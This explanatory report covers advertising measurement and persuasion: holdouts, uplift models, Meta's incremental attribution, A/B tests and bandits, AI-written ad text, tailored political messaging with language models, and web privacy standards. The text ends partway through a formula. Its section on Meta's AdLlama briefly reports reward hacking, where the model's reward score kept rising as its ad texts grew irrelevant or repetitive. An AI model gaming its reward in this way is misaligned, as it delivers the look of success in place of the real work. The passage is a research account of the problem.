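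*Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) introduced a cheaper and more precise way to run holdouts. The platform runs the auction as usual for people in the control group and records each time the ad would have appeared, but shows them the next ad in line. Researchers can then compare people who saw the ad with people in the control group who would have seen it. An older method showed charity ads to the control group. Somebody had to pay for those ads, and a platform that optimises delivery would have shown them to different kinds of people than the advertiser's ad.

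A holdout gives the average effect of a campaign, but targeting requires an estimate for each type of person. A simple method is to train one model on people who could see the ad and another on people in the holdout, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. If the first model gives the woman a 4.7% chance of subscribing and the second gives her 4.1%, her estimated uplift is 0.6 percentage points.

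Both predictions contain errors, which may easily be larger than the difference between them. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) gives the example of a campaign that influences only 200 or 300 people in 100,000. Suppose 1% of people buy without the ad and 1.25% buy with it. An experiment with 100,000 people in each group would measure this uplift of 0.25 percentage points to within about 0.09 points. If researchers then divide everyone into 100 equal types, each type has 1,000 people per group, and the margin of error grows to about 0.9 points, more than three times the uplift.

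With so much noise, a model that ignores causation can choose better targets than one that estimates an ad's effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) compares a decision tree trained to estimate the effect of an ad with one trained only to predict who would convert without it. The second tree chose better targets because the features that predicted conversions also predicted the ad's effect. The causal tree should do better with enough data, but collecting that data requires showing and withholding ads at random, which may cost more than the better targeting is worth. *The Amenability Framework* likewise suggests targeting people who show strong interest in the product, on the theory that they are the easiest to influence.

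Guessing who is easiest to influence is risky, though. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a field experiment on reminders to renew an application for US student aid. Reminding the students least likely to apply on their own, an intuitive choice because they had the most to gain, did significantly worse than choosing students by estimated effect. The reminders seemed to work best on students who were already close to applying.

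In both cases, a weak push seems to have worked best on people who were already near a decision. If this is common, a platform that only predicts who will act may already be finding many of the people it can influence. But it will also spend money on reaching people like those in group A, who would buy without a push. Only an experiment can show how many of them there are.

### Predicting the result of a test nobody ran

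Holdouts cost money because the advertiser gives up some sales in the control group. Gordon and colleagues avoid running one for every campaign by training a model on past experiments. Each experiment is one row of training data, with facts about the campaign as the features and its measured effect as the outcome. The model then predicts the effect of a campaign that had no holdout.

The simplest version of the model uses the purchase rate among people who could see the ad to estimate what the rate would have been without it. If control groups in past tests usually bought about 80% as often as test groups, then for a new campaign with 500 purchases, the model would predict 400 without the ad and attribute the other 100 to the ad. The full version also uses features such as the budget, the industry, the click rate and the number of people who bought soon after clicking. Clicks can improve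 the estimate even if they don't cause purchases, as long as campaigns with many clicks tend to have larger effects.

The researchers trained the model on 2,226 Meta experiments and tested it on campaigns outside the training data. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.88 for incremental conversions per dollar. Incremental conversions are those that would not have happened without the ad. Last-click attribution, which credits a purchase to a recently clicked ad, scored 0.19.

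R² rose from 0.37 with 50 experiments in the training data to 0.81 with 1,600. It fell to 0.72 for advertisers not in the training data, and predicting results for travel companies from experiments in other industries lowered R² by 25 percentage points. A large platform has an advantage because it can pool tests from thousands of advertisers.

The practical gain was smaller than the difference in R² suggests. On whether a campaign had performed well enough to justify its budget, the researchers' model gave a different answer from the experiment in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for last-click attribution. Moakler works at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work part-time for Facebook and now hold positions at Amazon, whose advertising business uses a version of the method.

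This model estimates the effect of a campaign but does not select who should see an ad. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes extending it to individuals. An advertiser would routinely withhold ads from a random part of every audience, then use the accumulated results to train a model that takes one person's data as input. Its prediction for that person would still be an average over people with similar data.

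### Meta's Incremental Attribution

Meta offers advertisers this kind of optimisation through a setting called Incremental Attribution. According to the company's documentation, quoted by Social Media Today, standard attribution optimises for actions within a chosen period after somebody sees or clicks an ad, while the incremental setting uses "models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad".

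A simple version would multiply the advertiser's bid by the predicted uplift instead of the predicted action rate used in the ordinary auction. If the advertiser bids $20 per purchase, the ordinary calculation values an impression at $2.00 for someone in group A and $0.60 for someone in group B. With uplift, the values become $0.20 and $0.40, so the platform would bid more for people in group B.

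Advertisers turn the setting on without running their own holdout. In AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Fred Leach, a vice president at Meta, says the company trained the system on data from thousands of past campaigns. Gordon and colleagues say that Meta developed it independently of their work but along similar lines. AdExchanger describes the aim as finding customers who are new to the brand, which is slightly different from finding incremental conversions. Those include purchases by existing customers who buy because of the ad, but not purchases by new customers who would have bought anyway.

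Meta has published several estimates of how well the setting works:

- **About 20%.** Adegbola, in *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance*, reports an average improvement of 20% for advertisers in an early test. Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting* makes clear that this meant incremental conversions. The figure probably dates from August 2024, when Meta announced other features covered in the same article.
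- **46%.** PPC Land's *Meta tests profit based ROAS optimization for advertisers* (2025) dates this figure to Meta's results announcement in April 2025 and the worldwide launch to June 4. The comparison was with business-as-usual campaigns. According to PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* (2025), the number is an average across 37 Conversion Lift studies from July to October 2024.
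- **24%.** In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, gave this as the gain from the latest model over standard attribution. She said the product had reached a multi-billion-dollar annual run-rate within seven months of launch.

All of these figures come from Meta, which profits when advertisers believe them. The 46% is based on randomised tests, so it should not count people who would have bought anyway. But AdExchanger and PPC Land give no margin of error for it. The advertisers who tried the setting early may also have had the most to gain, which could be why the figure for a newer model is lower, although the two comparisons may have differed in other ways.

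The percentages are relative. If an ordinary campaign causes 200 extra purchases among 100,000 people, a 46% improvement raises the number to 292. This is a large gain for the advertiser, but the better targeting has changed the behaviour of fewer than one in a thousand people in the audience.

Results for a single company can be much larger. In 2024 the make-up brand Laura Geller ran a three-way test comparing its usual optimisation for clicks with versions of the incremental setting. The best version brought in 3.3 times as much incremental revenue per dollar, according to PPC Land's account of Meta's case study. Companies rarely publish case studies of disappointing results, so this one may not be typical.

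The incremental conversions that the setting reports to the advertiser are also predictions. If the model is wrong about the advertiser's kind of business, the choice of audience and the reported result may be wrong in the same direction, and the remedy is a new holdout. Meta's *Building a suite of truth*, a measurement guide for advertisers, recommends using the setting for day-to-day decisions and running regular Conversion Lift tests alongside it.

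The same guide argues that simpler attribution rules usually give Meta too little credit. In the median of 307 studies by 54 advertisers, these rules credited other channels with 31% of the conversions Meta had caused. Meta has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, because someone can see an ad on Instagram, never click it, and later buy the product through a search engine. Attribution can undercount these buyers while overcounting people who would have bought anyway. Google makes a weaker claim for its own "data-driven" attribution. It says that it calibrates this method using signals of incrementality and has found it to be associated with higher lift.

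A company that pays for a forecast of who will buy can say that it only wants to reach interested people, but a company that pays for uplift wants to reach people who would act differently without the ad. It therefore can't treat the change in their behaviour as a side effect, and has to defend both the change and how the ad causes it. This aim doesn't make the influence wrong, since a reminder about student aid shares it.

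### Persuadable voters

Political campaigns have the same problem as the meal-kit company, since money spent on loyal supporters or firm opponents wins few votes. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (2014), David Nickerson and Todd Rogers describe three kinds of score that American campaigns give to individual voters. One predicts behaviour such as turning out to vote, and another predicts support for a candidate. The third, a "responsiveness" score, is the only one that estimates uplift, because it predicts how the voter will react to contact from the campaign.

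A support score near 50% doesn't show that a voter is persuadable. It may only mean that the model has little information about the voter. If half of the people with a certain age, address and party registration are committed to each side, all of them get a score of 50%, even if none of them is open to persuasion.

To build a real persuadability model, a campaign contacts a random sample of voters, surveys them and a control group about their choice, and looks for the types of voter whose answers differ most between the groups. This is much harder than it is for a company selling meal kits, because ballots are secret and the campaign has to pay for survey answers. If 10,000 people respond and about half support the candidate, the campaign can measure the average effect to within about 2 percentage points. If it divides those people into ten equal types, the margin of error for each type is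 about 6 points, which is larger than the effect most campaigns could hope to have. Turnout is easier to study because public records in the United States show who voted.

To test such a model, a campaign can score a new set of voters, contact a random half of them, and check whether contact moves those with high scores more than those with low scores. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman provide less direct evidence in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The average effect on candidate choice was about zero. One of two rare exceptions occurred when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invested unusually heavily in identifying persuadable voters. This suggests that campaigns can sometimes find these voters, at considerable expense. But because the two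 conditions occurred together, the experiments cannot separate the effect of choosing the right voters from the effect of having something damaging to tell them.

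## How the wording of an ad is chosen, and whether tailoring it helps

After a campaign has found the people it can influence, it still has to decide what to tell them. Advertisers used to rely mostly on a copywriter's judgement. On a large platform, they can now show users several versions of an ad and keep the one that gets the most responses.

### Tests that need no theory

An A/B test shows two versions of an ad to two randomly chosen parts of an audience. When the meal-kit company gave its two ads 50,000 impressions each, the subscription rate was 0.8% for ad A, which pictured children, and 0.5% for ad B. With this many impressions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.1 percentage points, so a gap of 0.3 points is strong evidence that ad A will bring in more subscriptions.

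The company loses some sales by running the test, because half of the impressions go to the weaker ad. If it had shown ad A all 100,000 times, it could have expected about 800 subscriptions instead of 650. A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by shifting impressions during the test towards the version that is doing best. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to divide the coins between trying all of them and playing the one that has paid best so far.

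One common bandit method, Thompson sampling, gives each version a share of the impressions equal to the probability that it is the best. Suppose two meal-kit ads have had 1,000 impressions each, with 8 subscriptions for ad A and 5 for ad B. There is then a 79% chance that ad A is better, so it gets about 79% of the next impressions. If both ads had reached 5,000 impressions at the same rates, the chance would be 97%, and ad B would get only about 3% of the next impressions.

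Neither method requires knowing why an ad works. A simple bandit stores two numbers for each version, its impressions and its conversions. Those numbers would be the same whether Ad A won because it reminded parents of a real problem with weekday dinners, because it made them feel guilty about takeaways, or because the picture was brighter. According to Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, predictive analytics companies test 30,000 to 40,000 messages a day, too many for anyone to form a theory about each one.

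The numbers also don't show which people the wording persuaded. Ad A got 3 more subscriptions per 1,000 impressions than ad B, but nothing distinguishes those subscribers from the 5 per 1,000 who would have responded to either version. And without a holdout group that sees neither ad, an A/B test can't show how many people would have subscribed anyway.

A contextual bandit also takes facts about the person as input, and learns which version of the ad gets the most responses from people like them. It works much like the model that produces the predicted action rate, with the wording as one more input.

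### Audiences that are not comparable

When an advertising platform tests two ads, it randomly decides which half of the audience may see which ad. Within each half, the platform's usual predictions and auctions determine who actually sees it, so the two ads can reach different kinds of people, as the job ads on Facebook did. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, document this "divergent delivery" in their own experiment and explain how it can distort a test's result or even reverse it.

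They give the example of a landscaper who designs gardens with native plants and wants to know whether to advertise their beauty or the water they save. The platform might show the water ad mainly to nature lovers and the beauty ad mainly to people interested in home decoration. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| | Ad about beauty | Ad about saving water |
|---|---|---|
| Nature lovers who saw the ad | 3,000 | 8,000 |
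| Clicks from nature lovers | 66 (2.2%) | 160 (2.0%) |
| Decoration fans who saw the ad | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Clicks from decoration fans | 70 (1.0%) | 16 (0.8%) |
| **Total clicks from 10,000 people** | **136 (1.4%)** | **176 (1.8%)** |

The beauty ad does better with both groups but loses overall, because the platform showed it mostly to people who rarely click on landscaping ads. The landscaper would see only the bottom row, perhaps with a breakdown by age and gender, and might base the whole brand on saving water.

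*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, which gave them access to data outsiders never see. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on characteristics such as age and gender, and on the 72 numbers with which Meta summarises each user for ad ranking. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an audience that is 50% women and one that is 60% women. In 3,204 Conversion Lift tests, which have a holdout group, only 0.16% of the differences were that large.

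Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as intentional and useful. An advertiser who wants to know which ad will bring in more clicks gets a sensible answer, because the platform will favour the same kinds of people after the test. Divergent delivery is a problem for anyone who wants to know which wording is more persuasive. They found no imbalance in tests where both ads had identical settings, including budget, audience and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria. They found 17 more by searching two years of records, and the audiences in those were balanced too.

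A researcher can also leave the platform little choice over who sees an ad. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a field experiment on how the comments under a post affect readers' behaviour. The researchers gave each version the same budget, launched all the versions at once and tried to limit each person to one impression. They also spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen audience, so the platform's selection of viewers mattered much less.

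### AdLlama, a model trained on clicks

A bandit can only choose among versions that somebody has already written, and what it learns in one campaign does not carry over to the next. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained on the pooled results of many such tests to write new versions. It powers Text Generation, a feature that suggests alternatives to an advertiser's own text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad.

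Meta launched the feature in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate a set of curated ads. A larger language model wrote some of these examples, and human contractors wrote more for a later version, both following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". This training teaches a model how ads are supposed to sound, but not which ones people click. AdLlama starts from the later version and adds information about clicks in three steps.

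Before Meta offered AI-written text, many advertisers were already using a tool that tests several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the picture, title and targeting settings the same. Jiang and colleagues took about 7 million pairs of texts from these tests and labelled the text in each pair with the higher click rate as the winner. They included only texts with at least 2,000 impressions.

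**Training a reward model.** The reward model gives a score, r(x, y), to a new text y written for an original ad x. It turns the scores of two texts into a probability that the first will get the higher click rate:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

This is the same curve that turned the woman's score into a predicted action rate. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model until it gives the actual winners the highest probability it can.

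The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs that it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Noise in the labels limits how high this figure can go. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each has had 2,000 impressions. The better text will come out ahead only about 64% of the time, so even a judge that always picked the better text would agree with the label no more often than that.

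**Training the writer.** The language model then writes texts, receives scores from the reward model, and changes to make high-scoring texts more likely. This is reinforcement learning. The training looks for the model π that maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

In words, the model should write texts that score well, without drifting far from how it wrote before or going on too long. The numbers α and β set the strength of the penalties for length and drift, respectively. π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model, π, has moved from it. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the texts that the new model writes. For a text that the new model is 20 times as likely to write as the old one, this logarithm is about 3. If β were 0.1, the text would need about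 0.3 more points of reward to offset the penalty.

Without such penalties, the model could exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is an imperfect stand-in for readers. Even with the penalties, Jiang and colleagues found that the score kept rising after the texts had started to become irrelevant or repetitive, a problem known as reward hacking. They used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to choose a version from before the decline.

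None of these formulas includes a variable for the reader. Each comparison summarises the behaviour of thousands of people, but the training data records only which text won. AdLlama therefore writes the same suggestions for an ad regardless of who will see it. Meta's delivery system accounts for differences between readers later, when it selects which of the advertiser's versions to show to whom.

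### What the AdLlama trial measured

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States for ten weeks, from February 16 to April 25, 2024. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (p = 0.03), at roughly 3.3% of impressions compared with 3.1%. Given the standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anything from less than 1% to about 13%.

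Better writing may not account for all of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but no more ads. This suggests that they liked the text it offered, but it also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from. Meta randomised advertisers rather than readers, so the new texts may also have reached different people. The training pairs have a similar weakness, because Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the text. If the platform showed the two texts to different kinds of people, the reward model will have learned partly from differences between the audiences.

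The trial measured clicks, not purchases or what people believed after reading an ad. A click counted the same whether the headline informed the reader or aroused their curiosity. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers usually care more about conversions, but conversions are so rare that measuring them would have made the results much noisier.

Text Generation was using AdLlama by the time the paper appeared in July 2025. The model was trained once, on old ads written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it further on the results of AI-written ads, so it could adapt to new trends and find formats no advertiser had tried. That would suit Zuckerberg's plan to have Meta create and test ads for businesses.

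### When tailoring can beat one good message

AdLlama generates ad text for a general audience. The best-known fear about microtargeting is that a campaign will tailor an ad to one person, using their traits to choose words that will persuade them. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used data from tens of millions of Facebook users in the 2016 US election, made this fear famous.

Tailoring only helps if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose message 1 raises support for a policy by 6 points among young people and 4 points among older people, while message 2 raises it by 3 and 2 points. Young people are easier to persuade, but message 1 works better in both groups, so tailoring by age gains nothing. If message 2 instead raised support by 6 points among older people, a campaign with equal numbers of young and older people could raise support by 6 points in both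 groups by tailoring, compared with an average of 5 points using message 1 alone.

Reversals like this appear to be uncommon in politics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research finding that a persuasive political message tends to move people of different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. A fair test of tailoring therefore has to compare the tailored message with the best single message. Comparing it with a message written for the opposite kind of person makes tailoring look better, since few advertisers would choose that message on purpose.

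### Ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiments that did most to make tailoring look powerful. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users publicly endorsed. In a database of people's Likes and personality test results, they found that fans of "Stargate" tend to be introverted and fans of "Making People Laugh" tend to be extraverted. They then aimed ads at people with such Likes, without having a personality profile of anyone who saw the ads.

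In the first experiment, ads for a British beauty retailer reached 3.1 million women. Some ads were designed for introverts and others for extraverts, and each audience saw both kinds. Women whose ad matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, although they were no more likely to click. The second experiment used ads for a crossword app, designed for people who were high or low in openness, a liking for novelty over convention. People who saw matching ads were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

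| Audience | Matching ad | Opposite ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women (beauty retailer) | 16 | 8 |
| Extraverted women (beauty retailer) | 14 | 11 |
| People low in openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| People high in openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

The ratios of 1.54 and 1.31 compare matching ads with opposite ads. The retailer could also have shown everyone the ads for introverts, which did better overall. With two audiences of equal size, that would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 from matching. The gain from tailoring is about 11%, which could be due to chance, since there were only 390 purchases in the experiment. For the crossword app, the low-openness ad got more installs from both audiences, although the difference among people high in openness was not statistically significant. Showing that ad to everyone would have worked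 at least as well as matching.

A third experiment was closer to an ordinary business decision. A company was already advertising a puzzle game to fans of similar games, and the researchers worked out from their Likes that these fans were unusually introverted. They replaced the company's standard text, which promised "intense action", with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The share who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. Matz and colleagues argue that the new text was not simply more appealing to everyone, but the campaign still showed one message to one large audience.

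They also point out that a single Like is a crude measure of personality, and that a profile based on a person's full history might produce larger effects. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery system could have distorted the results. Among fans of "Stargate", for instance, Facebook might have shown the introvert ad to keener shoppers than it showed the extravert ad, so a difference in purchases could reflect who saw each ad rather than how it was worded. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain this pattern of results.

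Delivery was uneven for at least one ad, the high-openness crossword ad, which reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and 8,926 in the other, according to the published figures. This doesn't prove that the two audiences differed in ways that affected installs. But Burtch and colleagues have since shown that imbalance is common in Meta's A/B tests, so a similar experiment today would need evidence that its audiences were comparable.

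### Political messages written for one reader

Survey experiments avoid the problem of delivery because the researchers decide who sees each message. The disadvantage is that participants have agreed to read the message and know they are in a study.

In 2023, Tappin and colleagues tested political messages in advance and used machine learning to identify the most persuasive ones for different demographic groups. Hackenburg and Margetts describe this as the most extensive evaluation at the time. Microtargeting had a significant advantage over untargeted strategies, but the advantage depended on the issue. The method is a form of uplift modelling used to choose which message to show instead of whether to show an ad. Its estimates of how well a message fits a person are based entirely on how other people responded.

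Hackenburg and Margetts replaced the ready-made messages with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Participants reported up to nine facts about themselves, such as their age, education and political affiliation, and GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words while they waited. Some people received a message based on their own attributes, some received one based on false attributes, and others received the best message GPT-4 could write without personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each approach added to support for the message's position, compared with a control group.

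| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untailored | Tailored to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **4.8** | **6.2** | **3.1** |

The untailored messages did slightly better than the tailored ones on average, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.23). On China and NATO, the untailored messages did significantly better. Each extra fact GPT-4 was given about the reader added 0.13 points on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

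On NATO, the tailored message did far better than one tailored to false attributes of the reader, but worse than the untailored message. Without the untailored message for comparison, tailoring would have appeared to help. Matz and colleagues' first two experiments did not include an untailored message.

GPT-4 may have been bad at tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what people in a group believe, or reduced them to a stereotype that put them off. Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, warned against treating the result as proof that AI cannot improve personalised persuasion. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) agrees and repeats that the findings might be a lower bound for what such models can do.

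Some earlier evidence suggests that tailoring does help. In the last of four studies in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailoring them to each of 297 participants based on a personality test taken months earlier. These ads did better than ads written from generic prompts. The results may differ because of the products, the use of personality instead of demographics, or the quality of the generic ads.

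*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reported that people judged political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their openness, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that a warning did not remove the effect. The second paper again compared matching ads with mismatching ones, so it is stronger evidence that a poor fit can hurt an ad than that tailoring beats a good general message.

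### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, largely confirmed the result for GPT-4 with a different design. They ran two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, others read one written for them, and two further groups talked with the model. All the approaches changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, but the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one, even though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

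Argyle and colleagues also compared the messages and found that the tailored and generic texts differed in style but made much the same arguments. Their result is therefore good evidence that restating an argument for a particular reader adds little. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that give different people different reasons, such as crop prices for a farmer and hospital funding for a nurse.

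*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial ads written by AI with ads written by human experts. When the ads were matched to the personalities of 400 participants, the two did equally well, with the AI's ads winning 51.1% of the choices. The AI's ads had a clear advantage when they were written without information about the reader, winning 59.1% of the choices among 800 participants. These ads used appeals meant for everyone, such as the authority of an expert or the popularity of a product. However, the experiments did not compare tailored ads directly with untailored ones, and participants were choosing the ads they preferred, not buying products. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models wrote better donation appeals than humans across several levels of personalisation, so the models did not need personal data to outperform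 human writers there either.

*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) describes 48 quasi-experiments (comparisons without full random assignment) using ads about contested subjects such as climate change. The different appeals and formats worked about equally well on average. Individual people may still respond to different appeals, but this result gives no sign that finding the right one is the main problem. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a benefit from fitting replies to harmful posts to their context. However, a reply can address what somebody has just written, while the writer of an ad usually has only a list of traits.

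In November 2026, the literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* still described mixed findings. Some experiments had found that messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones, while other large studies had found little benefit over a strong generic prompt. The newer tests have not overturned the 2024 result, but they haven't shown that it holds generally either.

### How much the writer needs to know about the reader

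The evidence mostly supports the claim that advertisers can choose effective wording using only population-level knowledge. A message that works well on thousands of people will usually work about as well on the next person as one written for that person, and sometimes better. Where tailoring did help, it often relied on coarse facts such as a demographic group or a single Like. An advertiser can learn which message suits each group without understanding any individual in it.

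Delivery is different, because the platform uses a person's own history to decide whether to show them an ad. It can also use that history to tailor the wording without anyone writing an ad for that person. If a meal-kit company runs five versions of its ad, the platform can show the woman in the earlier example the version that people with similar histories tend to click. The survey experiments did not test this kind of tailoring. They gave GPT-4 a handful of facts that participants had reported, while Meta's models can draw on thousands of a person's past actions. To measure the benefit, a platform would have to randomly assign people to see either the best single text from a fixed set or a personalised choice from the same set. It would also have to stop its delivery system from making the two audiences different.

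Economic theory suggests that precise tailoring would matter a great deal if it worked. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) gives a simple example in which a monopolist sells a product that consumers value at anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally common. Without advertising, the seller's best price is 0.50. If ads raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, the best price rises to about 0.57. If the seller can choose how far to raise each person's valuation, it rises to about 0.82, because the seller can raise the valuations of people who would otherwise not buy to exactly the price and spend nothing on anyone else.

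The model assumes that an advertiser can move a chosen person's valuation to a chosen level. The experiments with tailored messages give little reason to think that wording can do this today. Platforms could come closer by varying how many ads each person sees, which requires a good estimate of uplift but no special insight into the person's character.

The weak effect of tailoring is therefore only partly reassuring. It makes it less plausible that a machine could find the right words to persuade each voter. But a message that works on almost everybody can work without data about its readers, so people cannot protect themselves from it by keeping their personality, politics or browsing history private.

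## What privacy protections in advertising cover and what they leave open

Privacy designs for online advertising mostly try to stop companies from tracking one person across websites. Companies have long done this with third-party cookies, which are identifiers that an advertising company stores in a person's browser while they visit another company's site. If a newspaper and a meal-kit shop both load content from the same advertising company, that company can recognise the browser on both sites and combine the visits in one record. A design can prevent such records and still show an advertiser which ad works best.

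### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google began the Privacy Sandbox in 2019 to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser without giving up targeted ads. Three of its parts covered the main stages of a campaign.

With Topics, Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into broad subjects, such as cooking, on the person's own device. It passed a few of these subjects to advertisers instead of a list of sites. Protected Audience moved the auction onto the device. The meal-kit shop could ask Chrome to store a note that somebody had looked at its boxes. When that person later opened a newspaper's site, Chrome compared the bids and displayed the winning ad, so the shop didn't need to know who was reading the newspaper. The Attribution Reporting API, a set of commands that websites could send to the browser, let Chrome match conversions to earlier impressions and release totals with random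 noise added.

In October 2025, Google announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) that it would retire all three designs and seven other Privacy Sandbox technologies, citing feedback about their value and "their low levels of adoption". Chrome was due to remove them around July 2026. Third-party cookies stayed, although users can choose to block them. This may help explain the low adoption, since companies had little reason to switch to tools that gave them less information while cookies still worked.

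### The proposed W3C standard

Google said it would keep working on attribution through the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a September 10 working draft with editors from Google, Meta and Mozilla, describes a system that every browser could use.

When an ad appears on a newspaper's site, the site can have the browser save a record of the impression, which stays on the device. If the person later subscribes to the meal kit, the shop's site requests a report from the browser. The browser looks for matching impressions and divides the credit among them. It returns an encrypted report even if it finds no impression, so the shop can't tell whether this customer saw an ad. The shop then sends the reports of many customers to an aggregation service jointly run by two independent organisations. The individual reports stay secret as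 long as at least one of the two is honest. The service sums the reports, adds noise and returns a total for each ad.

People can switch the system off. Their browsers then send reports that look normal but count as zero, so sites can't tell who has switched it off and treat them differently.

The standard is not final, and W3C's members have not endorsed it. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* shows that Chrome's developers plan to build a trial version, but it gives no dates. Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C’s Attribution API* reported that people close to the process expected a formal recommendation by the end of 2026.

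W3C argues that the standard helps fund websites, and acknowledges that ordinary users benefit only indirectly. Its reasoning is that better measurement helps advertisers move money to the ads that work. Sites can then charge more for ad space, and everybody gets the same free articles, including people who can't afford what the ads are selling. In Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*, Aram Zucker-Scharff, an engineer at The Washington Post who co-chairs the working group, says the group hopes to replace features that browsers acquired by accident with tools that people can understand and control. He also rejects the idea that the standard continues the Privacy Sandbox, because the work began earlier and takes place in public.

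Don Marti, a consultant who used to take part in these discussions, thinks the standard could increase the risks to privacy. A company can earn credit under it by showing an ad to somebody who was going to buy anyway, and finding such people takes data. Marti told Digiday that the proposal encourages companies to collect more of it so they can show these people ads just before they buy.

Marti's other main objection is economic. Toohey (2026), in *When Meta, Google, and Apple agree on "privacy," watch your wallet*, quotes a blog post in which Marti argues that search, social and app store ads "intercept demand after it has already been created elsewhere". For example, a search ad could take much of the credit for a reader who discovered the meal kit through a newspaper ad. In AdExchanger's *What Happens When The Attribution Cartel Meets Advertising’s Halo Effect?* (2026), Marti adds that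 ads work better on trusted sites and speculates that the big platforms will adjust the system until this advantage no longer appears in the results.

The draft gives some support to the objection about people who were going to buy anyway. W3C warns that crediting an ad for such purchases gives a false impression of how well it works, and recommends randomised trials. The system could support a trial by counting the control group separately, but the web has no built-in way to keep a person in the same group across sites. W3C also acknowledges that companies can't check impressions for fraud on their own servers, because the records exist only on people's devices. But attribution with cookies already rewards ads that reach people who are about to buy. Marti would have to show that the new system, which no browser has deployed yet, makes this worse.

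Both sides want advertisers to find out which ads work, but they disagree about who should measure this, who gets the credit and how much data the measurement requires.

### What the noise guarantees

Differential privacy sets an exact limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. M is the method that turns a dataset into a published result, including the random noise. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

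Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

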